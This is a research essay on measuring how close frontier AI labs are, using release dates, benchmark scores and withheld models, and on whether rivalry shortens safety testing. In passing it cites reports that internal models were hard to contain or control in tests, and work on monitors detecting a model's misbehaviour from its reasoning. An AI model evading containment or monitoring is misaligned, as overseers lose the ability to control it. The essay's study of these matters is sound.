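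Most of the variation between the periods comes from differences in definition, but a tally can also miss a lab altogether. Neither Segreto nor SwiftAlerts records a frontier model from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025. Yet in mid-July 2026 Arena ranked a Meta model sixth, behind only Anthropic's models, and Llama 4 was much too weak to rank that high.

A faster cadence need not mean faster progress either. A lab that splits one large improvement into two releases halves its interval without getting any better. Segreto thinks that part of the recent acceleration came from this change, which labs can make only once. SwiftAlerts set out to test AI writer Ethan Mollick's suggestion that labs were releasing faster because their models helped to build the next ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had both increased their cadence, but SwiftAlerts notes that more funding, better management or a decision to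 release more often would produce the same pattern.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with the problem by testing for acceleration on four versions of the same data. The table shows how each version would treat Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked second on the ECI when Anthropic released it in November 2025.

| Version of the data | What it contains | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
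| Record-setters | Releases that beat every earlier model | Left out |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Included |
| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day | No effect |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line between one record-setter and the next | No effect |

The interpolated version prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. All four versions led Epoch AI to the same broad conclusion, that progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures it studied. That agreement makes the finding about the frontier's pace more credible, but it doesn't tell us about the distance between labs. Three of the four versions ignore any release that failed to set a record, so they can't show a lagging lab narrowing the gap.

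To measure gaps, an analyst can apply the daily maximum to each lab separately, as in the worked examples above. Interpolating between releases would be a mistake because it can give the frontier a score that no released model had reached. At the end of November 2025, for example, it would put the frontier at about 154.1, halfway between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.

### Four labs in 25 days

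Late 2025 is a good test of what release dates can show, because four labs released major models within 25 days. The dates for xAI, Google and OpenAI come from their own announcements: *Grok 4.1* (xAI, 2025), *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) and *Introducing GPT-5.2* (OpenAI, 2025). The date for Anthropic's model comes from Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

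| Date | Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 (xAI) | – |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1 |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 6 |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 17 |

The average interval is eight days, the same as Segreto's figure for 2026. TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) also counts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released on 19 November, and concludes that the state of the art changed three times in seven days. On the ECI it changed once that week, when Gemini 3 Pro took first place. The other two changes depend on each company's claim to lead in particular kinds of work.

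Even the one-day interval between xAI and Google is uncertain. xAI began sending a growing share of its users to early builds of Grok 4.1 on 1 November, without telling them, and announced the model on 17 November. According to VentureBeat (2025), developers could not use it through xAI's paid API until 19 November. Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, therefore came 17 days after Grok 4.1, one day after it, or one day before it, depending on which date counts as Grok 4.1's release.

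Google's previous release is equally hard to identify. Cai wrote for Reuters that Gemini 3 arrived eleven months after the second generation, but it arrived less than eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the ECI in March 2025.

The response times to Gemini 3 Pro are longer than the release gaps. These use the scores from Epoch AI's lead-spell study.

| Days after Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI | Anthropic |
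|---|---|---|
| Next release | 1 (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | 6 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| First model to match it on the ECI | 23 (GPT-5.2) | 79 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Anthropic's release gap was six days, but its response time was 79 days. Anthropic's and OpenAI's response times both depend on which version of the scores is used. In the scores published that December, GPT-5.2 was two points below Gemini 3 Pro, so an analyst at the time would have concluded that OpenAI had not caught up. A later version of Epoch AI's page gives Opus 4.5 a score of 152 and Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153. If a one-point difference counts as a tie, Anthropic's response time falls to six days.

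The cluster could easily have arisen by chance. Segreto counted 24 releases in 2025. If they had been scattered at random over the year, there would be about a 73 percent chance that at least one 25-day block contained four or more. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is counted as a fifth release in the cluster, the chance of a block with five or more is still about 32 percent. Google also could not have built Gemini 3 in response to a model that xAI announced the day before.

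There is direct evidence that OpenAI reacted to Google. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" on 1 December and told employees to put off plans for advertising in ChatGPT and concentrate on improving the models. GPT-5.2 came out ten days later. Swagath (2025), in *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.2 improvements*, also says the release followed a decision to speed up development because of Gemini 3.

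Ten days is too short to train a frontier model, so GPT-5.2 must have been well advanced by then. OpenAI's 23-day response time mostly reflects when it chose to release the model, and is little indication of how long it would have needed to build a match from scratch. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees reportedly asked for a later release to improve the model further. The same article says the memo came as ChatGPT's traffic was declining and OpenAI feared losing consumers to Google, so the pressure may have come from market share as much as from benchmark scores.

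The labs were fairly close that autumn, but the evidence for this is in the scores, since the release dates could have been the same even if the four models had been far apart in ability. After Gemini 3 Pro's release, the top two labs on the ECI were less than three points apart. On Artificial Analysis's coding index, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at 62 and Opus 4.5 had 60. Arena scores were less even on the day of xAI's announcement, when Grok 4.1 led the best model from any other company by 31 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 54 percent.

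### A simulated release race

Zhang and colleagues' model of release timing shows how two equally capable labs can appear far apart. In this model, two identical labs draw on a research frontier that advances steadily. Each month, each lab either pays a fixed cost to release an AI model at the frontier or keeps selling its older one. The fixed cost represents expenses such as evaluation, safety work and preparing to serve the AI model to customers. Customers choose between the released AI models according to the demand formula described above.

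In that formula, a developer gains more customers from a lead than it loses from an equal deficit, so each developer does better by occasionally jumping ahead than by keeping level with its rival. The two never release in the same month, and they alternate in the lead.

| Cost of a release (share of yearly market revenue) | Releases per developer per year | Lead changes per year | Median wait after a rival's release |
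|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 12 | 1 month |
| 0.6–0.8% | 4 | 8 | 2 months |
| 1–3% | No stable pattern | – | – |
| 4% | 1.5 | 3 | 6 months |
| 6% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 5 months |

The developers have the same research capability throughout, but their released models are never equally capable. When a release costs 6 percent of revenue, each developer releases five months after the other, so the public gap is always about five months of progress, or almost six points at 14 ECI points a year. The dating rule used earlier ends a parity period when the gap exceeds 3.5 points, so under it these two would never be at parity. When a release costs 0.4 percent, the gap is one month, or about 1.2 points, and they would always be at parity under the same rule. Requirements that made testing more expensive could therefore make two labs look further apart without changing what either could build.

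Zhang and colleagues also found that a planner who counted customers' benefits as well as profits would release more often than the competing developers do. Their model doesn't include the risk of accidents, so this result doesn't show whether faster releases would be safe.

Real releases can follow each other faster than the simulation's monthly steps allow. Anthropic, which led in revenue on OpenRouter for most of the period, released 8 of the 30 frontier versions in the archived data. Its median frontier release came one week after a rival's.

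That is sooner than chance would suggest. Rivals released the other 22 versions over 116 weeks, so if Anthropic's timing had been unrelated to theirs, the median wait would have been nearly four weeks. Eight releases are too few to rule out chance, though. Even if the timing was related, Anthropic may have hurried to answer its rivals, or they may have hurried to launch before Anthropic did.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

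All these dates leave out models that a company has built but not released. In 2026 such models became important enough to change the dates of parity periods.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes how the company restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the affected systems. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion.

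The public could not use a model of this class until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

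On 16 June, during the withdrawal, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index with 60 points but noted that nobody could use it. Anthropic led OpenAI by five points if Fable 5 was counted, but by only one point if Claude Opus 4.8 was counted instead.

The next table uses the lead-spell study's scores to show the ECI gap between OpenAI and Anthropic under three definitions. The last column assumes Mythos Preview would have scored the same as Fable 5.

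| From | Models released so far | Models customers could use that day | Counting Mythos Preview from 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | OpenAI by 2.36 | OpenAI by 2.36 | Anthropic by 3.09 |
| 16 April | OpenAI by 1.60 | OpenAI by 1.60 | Anthropic by 3.09 |
| 23 April | OpenAI by 4.98 | OpenAI by 4.98 | OpenAI by 0.29 |
| 28 May | OpenAI by 3.02 | OpenAI by 3.02 | OpenAI by 0.29 |
| 9 June | OpenAI by 0.29 | OpenAI by 0.29 | OpenAI by 0.29 |
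| 12 June | OpenAI by 0.29 | OpenAI by 3.02 | OpenAI by 0.29 |
| 1 July | OpenAI by 0.29 | OpenAI by 0.29 | OpenAI by 0.29 |

In the released-model series, the long parity period identified earlier ends on 22 April 2026. If Mythos Preview counts, the gap never exceeds 3.5 points and the period has no break. But the last column is unfair to OpenAI because it includes Anthropic's unreleased model and none of OpenAI's, and OpenAI probably already had some version of GPT-5.5 Pro in early April.

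The withdrawal matters more on the later scores, where OpenAI's lead over Opus 4.8 was 3.98 points, above the exit threshold. The period that began on 9 June would have ended after three days, and a new one would have begun on 1 July. By 2 August, when those data end, the new period would have lasted 32 days instead of the 54 counted earlier, so it would not have met the 49-day minimum.

A study of customers or sales should use the models available on each day, since a withdrawn model brings in no revenue. The withdrawal changed little for a study of the race between labs, because Anthropic still had the model and could use it to build the next one.

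A lab's newest release also may not be its best model in every field. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as the best available model at coding and knowledge work but behind the company's Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. A researcher studying cyber risk would have to date the two models separately.

### How delays distort the public gap

By November 2026, the gap between internal and public models had apparently grown. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

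If two labs hold their models back for the same length of time, the lag between their public models is accurate but out of date. If they hold them back for different lengths of time, the lag itself is wrong:

apparent lag = true lag + follower's delay − leader's delay

Suppose one lab is two months ahead of its rival but waits four months before releasing a model, while the rival waits one. The rival's apparent lag is 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 month, so the leader seems to be a month behind. A lab that pauses releases will seem to fall further behind every time a rival releases a model, whatever progress the lab makes internally.

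These delays probably vary between models. Landolt and colleagues treat the delay as a choice by a lab whose new model can help both defenders and attackers. Defenders have more to do than attackers, because they must test a patch and wait for users to install it, so giving the model to both sides at once doesn't help defenders and can hurt them. Giving it to defenders first does help them, and the lab weighs this benefit against the harm to itself from postponing the public release. In their simulations, giving defenders early access was better for the lab than either immediate release or complete secrecy.

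The estimates of the models' abilities are rough because they came from a panel of language models acting as experts. The game also has no rival lab, so it can't show how much competition would shorten the delay. But its logic suggests that labs should hold back the most dangerous models longest. If the leader's models are usually the most dangerous, public scores will understate its lead most when that lead is large.

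### Hidden progress and the temptation to race

Delays also affect how labs behave. In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden progress, new capability earns no profit and creates no risk until the firm deploys it after a fixed delay L.

Both firms begin by advancing at the speed of safety research, g, where the maximum speed is 1. If one of them secretly switches to full speed, it gains 1 − g units of capability on its rival per unit of time. If the rival takes time L to find out, the lead by then is L(1 − g). The rival then switches to full speed too, but since both firms now advance at the same rate, the lead never closes.

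The table shows how the delay changes the decision in the earlier example with a disaster risk of 0.75 per unit of time. Payoffs are multiples of each firm's initial profit rate.

| Delay before the rival finds out | Payoff from keeping pace | Payoff from secretly racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.364 |
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.380 |
| 0.27 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.418 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.436 |

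A delay below the 0.27 limit makes it possible for both firms to hold back but doesn't guarantee that they will, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside group such as METR track research from inside the company.

In the model, a firm's rival learns of new capability on the day the firm deploys it, but the two dates can differ. OpenAI heard about Mythos Preview 63 days before the public could use a comparable model, so it could begin responding earlier than a release date would suggest. A researcher applying the model therefore needs both the date rivals learned of an advance and its release date.

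The assumption that internal models create no risk is harder to defend if, as Axios reported, companies have had trouble containing them. Firms in the model that keep their deployed capability exactly at the safety level already have internal capability above it. If internal models are dangerous too, even these firms are taking a risk, and the payoffs in the table would change.

### Reacting to beliefs about a rival

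When a company doesn't know how advanced its rival is, a safety warning from that rival can affect its estimate. Ding models a lab that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. The warning helps defenders, but it also gives a competitor reason to think the lab is ahead, because advanced projects find dangerous capabilities more often.

The competitor then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up. The confirmed danger is a reason not to speed up, but the news that the competitor may be behind is a reason to. In Ding's model, the competitor speeds up only if it thinks the lab is sufficiently likely to be advanced. Advanced labs lose more when a competitor speeds up, so they keep quiet more often, and the competitor takes this into account.

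Here is an example with invented numbers. Sixty percent of the labs that find such a danger are advanced, and the competitor is willing to speed up if it thinks the chance that the lab is advanced is at least 50 percent. Publishing brings the lab a benefit of 1 and a loss of between 0 and 10, with every value in that range equally likely. If the competitor speeds up, an advanced lab loses 2 and a less advanced lab loses 1.

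| Benefit of publishing | Advanced labs that publish | Less advanced labs that publish | Competitor's estimate after a warning | Warnings after which it speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 50% | 50% |

The competitor can't speed up after every warning, because then so few advanced labs would publish that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. Doubling the benefit, for instance with a government subsidy for reporting, doubles the number of warnings, and the competitor speeds up after twice as large a share of them. Its estimate of the lab's progress is 50 percent in both cases, so studying the gap between labs, or even what labs believed about the gap, would not explain the change.

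The result depends on the competitor having a real chance of catching up. If the lab's lead were too large to overcome, news of its progress would discourage the competitor instead.

The evidence that labs behave this way is suggestive. Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded a program, running since February, that gives trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity. Ding cautions that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. A clearer case is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Because it was responding to a rumor, a series of gaps would have no rival release to mark that date.

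## How the choice of measure changes conclusions about caution

A caution indicator is an observable sign that a lab took care before releasing a model, such as days of outside testing, a safety report on launch day, or early access for a small group. The six releases below are far too few to settle whether close rivalry makes labs less careful, but they show how much the answer depends on which releases a researcher labels as made during close rivalry.

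### Six releases and their caution indicators

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 after six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), one reason for the delay was concern that racing would lower safety standards. The company also asked expert forecasters how different launch plans would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow it, but OpenAI launched without waiting that long.

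Estimates of how long GPT-4o was tested before OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024 vary widely with the measure used. That July, a Washington Post article cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. Its headline gave employees' view that the company had "failed" its first test. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says that outside testers had versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before launch. OpenAI published the card on 8 August, 87 days after launch.

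OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to o3 when it announced the model, 117 days before release. xAI tested Grok 4.1 for 16 days on users who didn't know about the trial, which was closer to an unannounced launch than to a precaution.

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI hurried the release of GPT-5.2. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that business customers had tried the model for "several weeks" before its launch on 11 December 2025, so it existed before Sam Altman's "code red" memo of 1 December. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said that the memo had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that executives also said the model had been in development for "many months". However, Sun (2025) relays a report in The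 Verge that OpenAI had moved the launch forward to 9 December from later in the month.

Both accounts can be true. If the original date was no later than 31 December, competition brought the launch forward by at most 20 days. The employees who reportedly asked for a delay wanted time to improve the model, so their request isn't evidence that OpenAI cut safety testing.

OpenAI published its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on GPT-5.2's launch day and added a section 134 days later. The new section covers how easily a second model can detect misbehaviour by reading GPT-5.2's written reasoning, and reports somewhat worse results than for GPT-5. An indicator that records only whether a report appeared on launch day would miss the later addition.

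Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff widely use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the first time it had held such a review. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model 42 days later. Outside groups, including government organizations, had also tested it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists eight named partners with access, including Google, and more than 40 other organizations.

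| Release | Reported preparation or testing | Safety report | First access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | About 180 days | Same day | Subscribers and a waiting list |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 7 days (catastrophic risks) or about 70 (outside testers) | 87 days later | Text and images, with the new voice mode later |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | Up to 117 days | Same day | Safety researchers, then paying users |
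| Grok 4.1, 17 November 2025 | 16 days | Same day | Some users, without notice |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | "Several weeks" | Same day, with a later addition | Business customers, then paying users |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 42 days | Same day | Partners only |

The second column mixes different activities. OpenAI was still improving GPT-4 during its six months, GPT-5.2's customers were testing how useful the model was, and Anthropic's 42 days began with ordinary internal use. The number of days that outside safety testers had a nearly final model would be a better indicator, but companies don't report this consistently.

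The indicators also measure effort, which is different from safety. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review of the model, found no major safety concerns despite the quick release.

### Which releases count as close

The next table labels the six releases using four measures of closeness. The ECI gaps use scores from Epoch AI's lead-spell study. A plus sign means the releasing lab was ahead of its best rival on release day, counting the new model if it was public. The two ECI thresholds are 2.33 points (about two months of progress at the recent pace) and 3 points.

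On Arena, "close" means within 21 points, which corresponds to a 53 percent win rate. In the market column, it means OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenues were within a factor of 1.6 of each other. In the last column, it means the highest-scoring rival model had come out no more than 30 days earlier, which is an arbitrary cutoff.

| Release | ECI gap | Within 2.33? | Within 3? | Close on Arena? | Close in revenue? | Close in release dates? |
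|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +16.47 | No | No | – | – | Yes (18 days) |
| GPT-4o | +1.92 | Yes | Yes | – | – | No (74 days) |
| o3 | +2.18 | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes (22 days) |
| Grok 4.1 | −3.38 | No | No | No (31 ahead) | – | No (41 days) |
| GPT-5.2 | +1.29 | Yes | Yes | No (at least 31 behind) | No (ratio 2.3) | Yes (23 days) |
| Mythos Preview | −2.36 | No | Yes | Yes (8 ahead) | Yes (ratio 1.0 to 1.4) | No (33 days) |

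A dash means the measure did not exist yet or would require archived or private figures. Epoch AI has no score for Grok 4.1, so that row uses xAI's older Grok 4. The Mythos Preview row uses Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

The Arena figures for GPT-5.2 and Mythos Preview come from the weeks before each release. xAI led by 31 points on 17 November 2025, so OpenAI was at least that far behind. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reports that Google led most of Arena's rankings when GPT-5.2 appeared.

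Release dates can be very misleading, as in the case of GPT-4. Its best-scoring rival, Meta's LLaMA-65B, had come out 18 days earlier, so the two labs count as close in the last column. Yet there is a gap of almost ten points between the error ranges of the two models' ECI scores.

The market column depends on which sales the researcher counts. OpenAI had about 2.3 times Anthropic's total revenue when it released GPT-5.2, which puts the two far apart. But in Menlo Ventures' 2025 estimates of business spending on APIs, Anthropic received 1.48 times as much as OpenAI, which would count as close.

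The next table compares testing times, counting GPT-4o's as 7 days, o3's as 117 days and "several weeks" as 21 days. It uses medians because GPT-4's six months would dominate an average.

| Measure of closeness | Median when close | Median when not close | Apparent link |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, within 2.33 points | 21 days (3 releases) | 42 days (3) | Holds |
| ECI, within 3 points | 31.5 days (4) | 98 days (2) | Holds |
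| ECI, within 1 point | No releases | 31.5 days (6) | No comparison possible |
| Arena, within 21 points | 42 days (1) | 18.5 days (2) | Reverses |
| Revenue, ratio up to 1.6 | 42 days (1) | 21 days (1) | Reverses |
| Release dates, within 30 days | 117 days (3) | 16 days (3) | Reverses |

Even the two ECI results that support the link are fragile. Without GPT-4, the median at the 2.33-point threshold is still lower for close releases, at 21 days against 29. At 3 points the link reverses, with a median of 31.5 days for close releases against 16 days for the only other release. The results differ because Mythos Preview, and no other release, changes label between the two thresholds. Its gap is 2.36 points, 0.03 above the lower threshold.

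The result also depends on which day the gap is measured. A lab chooses how long to test a new model while that model is still unreleased, so there is a good case for using the gap on the day before release. By that measure, OpenAI was 0.71 points ahead before GPT-4o, 2.18 behind before o3 and 2.95 behind before GPT-5.2. At a threshold of 2.33 points, only GPT-4o and o3 count as close, with a median of 62 days, against 21 for Grok 4.1, GPT-5.2 and Mythos Preview. (GPT-4 drops out because OpenAI's earlier models have no scores.) The link reverses, but only because of one model, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of o3's 117 days was spent on testing.

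The choice of caution indicator can matter just as much. If GPT-4o counts as 70 days because outside testers had it from early March, the median for close releases at 2.33 points rises from 21 to 70 days, and the link reverses even though the labels stay the same. If the indicator is whether a release had a safety report on launch day, the link disappears when parity is measured by Arena or revenue, because every release labeled under those measures had a report.

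Another problem with measuring the gap on release day is that it includes the new model. A large improvement puts a leading lab further ahead and also gives it more to test. GPT-4 was a large improvement, while GPT-5.2 came out 28 days after GPT-5.1, with safety measures that OpenAI described as largely the same as for previous models. The difference in testing between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could reflect the size of the improvement, even if OpenAI paid no attention to its rivals.

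### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview only to partners is the clearest act of restraint among the six. The researcher's choice of models and scores determines whether it counts for or against the claim that close rivalry makes labs careless. The table applies the three-point threshold to Anthropic and OpenAI on 7 April 2026, and assumes that Mythos Preview would have scored the same as Claude Fable 5.

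| Models counted | Anthropic's gap to OpenAI | Close? | The restraint counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models, lead-spell study's scores | −2.36 | Yes | Against the claim |
| Public models, later scores | −3.57 | No | For |
| Also counting Mythos Preview | +3.09 | No | For |
| Also counting Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro | −0.29 | Yes | Against |

In the first row, Anthropic was slightly behind a rival and held its model back anyway. In the third, its lead was large enough that it could wait, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts when labs can see each other's capabilities. The fourth row assumes that OpenAI already had GPT-5.5 Pro, which it released 16 days later.

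The second row supports the claim only crudely, because the gap is large enough to count as "not close" but Anthropic is the lab that is behind. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, so restraint from a lab well behind would count against that model.

The third row is also sensitive to the assumed score. If Mythos Preview had scored 160.9 instead of the assumed 161.0, Anthropic would have been within three points of OpenAI, and the restraint would count against the claim. Epoch AI lists an early version of the model but gives it no score.

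OpenAI was in a similar position before it released GPT-5.2. Its public models trailed Google's, but according to Fortune (2025), Altman said in a memo that an upcoming model beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

| Case | Public gap before the release | Gap counting the lab's unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google, 1 December 2025 | −2.95 | +1.29 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 7 April 2026 | −2.36 | +3.09 |

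The public gaps are nearly the same, although OpenAI reportedly brought its release forward and Anthropic withheld its model. The private gaps differ, and the lab with the bigger lead showed more restraint, as race models predict. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and both private gaps leave out anything the rival had not released. Still, a study that used only public scores could not have found this difference.

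Measuring parity by a lab's own sense of alarm could mislead, because a "code red" does not prove that a rival is close. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying that the company declares code reds to focus staff on one topic.

Anthropic's restraint may also have had little to do with rivals. The company said its decision was largely due to the model's cybersecurity skills and that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. In Landolt and colleagues' model, a lab has a reason to let defenders use such an AI system first even if it has no competitors. If that was Anthropic's reason, the release is weak evidence about racing, whichever label it gets.

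Holding Mythos Preview back also affected its label. If Anthropic had released it to everyone on 7 April, the release would have counted as "not close". Delays like this can put some of the most careful releases in the "close" group.

### How wrong labels shrink a difference

Suppose labs test for an average of 30 days outside parity and 20 days within it. The researcher labels each release, but only 70 percent of those labelled "parity" were at parity, and only 80 percent of those labelled "not parity" were outside it.

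| Label | Calculation | Average testing time |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 | 23 days |
| Not parity | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 | 28 days |

The researcher observes a difference of 5 days, although the true difference is 10. In general:

observed difference = true difference × (share of "parity" labels that are right + share of "not parity" labels that are right − 1)

Here the multiplier is 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5. If half the labels in each group were right, the multiplier would be zero and the difference would disappear. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many releases, and there are few releases available.

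Error rates like these are plausible. With a three-point threshold, the two vintages of the ECI classify 103 of the 306 days from August 2025 to June 2026 differently (34 percent), and at least one vintage must be wrong on each of those days.

The 70 and 80 percent are shares of the labels, not of the true cases. If a method correctly identifies 70 percent of releases made at parity and 80 percent of the others, the multiplier also depends on how common parity is. When 80 percent of all releases happen at parity, most of the "not parity" labels are wrong:

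- Out of 100 releases, 80 are at parity. The method labels 56 of them correctly and calls the other 24 "not parity".
- Of the remaining 20, it labels 16 correctly and calls 4 "parity".
- The "parity" group has 56 correct labels out of 60, and the "not parity" group has 16 out of 40.

The multiplier is then 0.93 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.33, and the observed difference is only 3.3 days.

All of this assumes that labeling errors are unrelated to testing time. Among releases truly at parity, mislabeled releases must have had the same average testing time as correctly labeled ones, and the same must hold among releases outside parity. The Mythos Preview case suggests this assumption can fail, because waiting longer can itself cause the wrong label.

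In an invented set of 100 releases, 50 were at parity and had 20 days of testing each. Of the 50 outside parity, 25 had 20 days of testing and 25 had 40, so the averages are again 20 days at parity and 30 days outside it. Suppose the labs that tested for 40 days looked level with their rivals because they waited, and the researcher labels those releases "parity".

| Label | Releases | Average testing time |
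|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 with 20 days, 25 with 40 days | 26.7 days |
| Not parity | 25 with 20 days | 20 days |

Two thirds of the "parity" labels and all of the "not parity" labels are right, so the formula predicts that the researcher will see 6.7 days of the 10-day difference. Instead, testing appears to be 6.7 days longer at parity. These labels are more accurate overall than those in the first example, but they lead to the opposite conclusion.

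If the errors are random and the researcher knows how common they are, dividing the observed difference by the multiplier gives the true difference. That correction would make the second example worse. Fixing that example requires knowing which models the labs held back and for how long.

### Using release dates for both closeness and caution

A study is circular if it defines parity by the time between rivals' releases and measures caution by how quickly labs release. A lab that tests for less time releases sooner, which puts its release closer to its rival's last one.

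Suppose a lab finishes training a model at a random time in the 30 days after a rival's release. It then tosses a coin to decide whether to test for 10 or 40 days, and pays no attention to the rival. A researcher calls a release "close" if it comes within 30 days of the rival's.

| Testing time | Release comes | Share labelled close |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 to 40 days after the rival's | Two thirds |
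| 40 days | 40 to 70 days after the rival's | None |

Every release in the "close" group had 10 days of testing. The other group averages 32.5 days of testing, because three quarters of its releases had 40 days. The researcher finds a difference of 22.5 days even though the lab never reacted to its rival.

In the six real releases, by contrast, models received more testing when release dates were close. Circularity can't explain this result because it would produce the opposite one. Chance is a likelier explanation, since two of the three models in the "close" group, GPT-4 and o3, had by far the longest preparation times.

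A similar problem arises when labs split large improvements into smaller, more frequent releases. In a study, the labs would appear closer together and less cautious in the same year, even if they tested each improvement as much as before.

To avoid this, a study should measure closeness and caution from different records. It can measure closeness with test scores, and caution with the dates on which outside testers received a model. The two measures are still partly connected, because public scores also change on release dates. Using the scores from the day before a release removes the most direct connection.

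### Labs ahead, labs behind and the number of periods

A study can also miss a real effect by grouping leading labs with trailing ones. In a hypothetical case, a leader tests less when its rival is close, while a follower tests more as it catches up because it no longer needs to take risks.

| Position | Testing when the rival is far away | Testing when the rival is close |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 30 days | 15 days |
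| Behind | 10 days | 25 days |
| Average | 20 days | 20 days |

When the labs are close, one tests for 15 more days and the other for 15 fewer, so their combined average doesn't change. Including each lab's position in the analysis, as Fernández Domingos and Han did in their experiment, would show both effects.

With real releases, it isn't always clear which row applies. OpenAI was 2.18 points behind Google the day before it released o3 and 2.18 points ahead on release day. A dataset that records only the size of the gap would show no change. One that records the position on release day would count o3 as a leader's release, although OpenAI's public models were behind when it decided to launch.

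Splitting the data by position leaves even fewer cases in each group, and the number of cases is already smaller than it looks. Applying the earlier dating rule to the lead-spell study's scores from March 2023 onwards gives four parity periods:

- 29 February to 11 September 2024
- 22 October to 16 December 2024
- 24 February 2025 to 22 April 2026
- from 9 June 2026

The last period reached the minimum duration only in the later data. Progress was slower before September 2024, so the rule's thresholds represent more months in the first period than in the others. GPT-4 came out before the first period and GPT-4o during it. The other four releases fall in the third period. Labs in the same period face much the same rivals, regulations and testing methods, so these four releases are not independent tests of parity's effects.

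The six releases therefore cover three periods, only one of which was outside parity. GPT-4's long preparation suggests that caution was greatest in that period, but even if it was, this would happen by chance one time in three.

A dataset with releases from all eight periods, four at parity and four not, would be better but still small. There are 70 ways to choose four periods out of eight. If all four periods outside parity had more caution than every parity period, a standard two-sided rank test would give p = 2/70, or 2.9 percent. A single pair out of order would give 5.7 percent, above the usual threshold for significance, and one wrong label could cause that.

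### Fixing the measure in advance

Researchers can limit these problems by choosing their measures before they see the results. They have to decide in advance both how to date parity periods and which indicator of caution to use, since GPT-4o's testing time was either 7 days or 70, depending on how it is measured.

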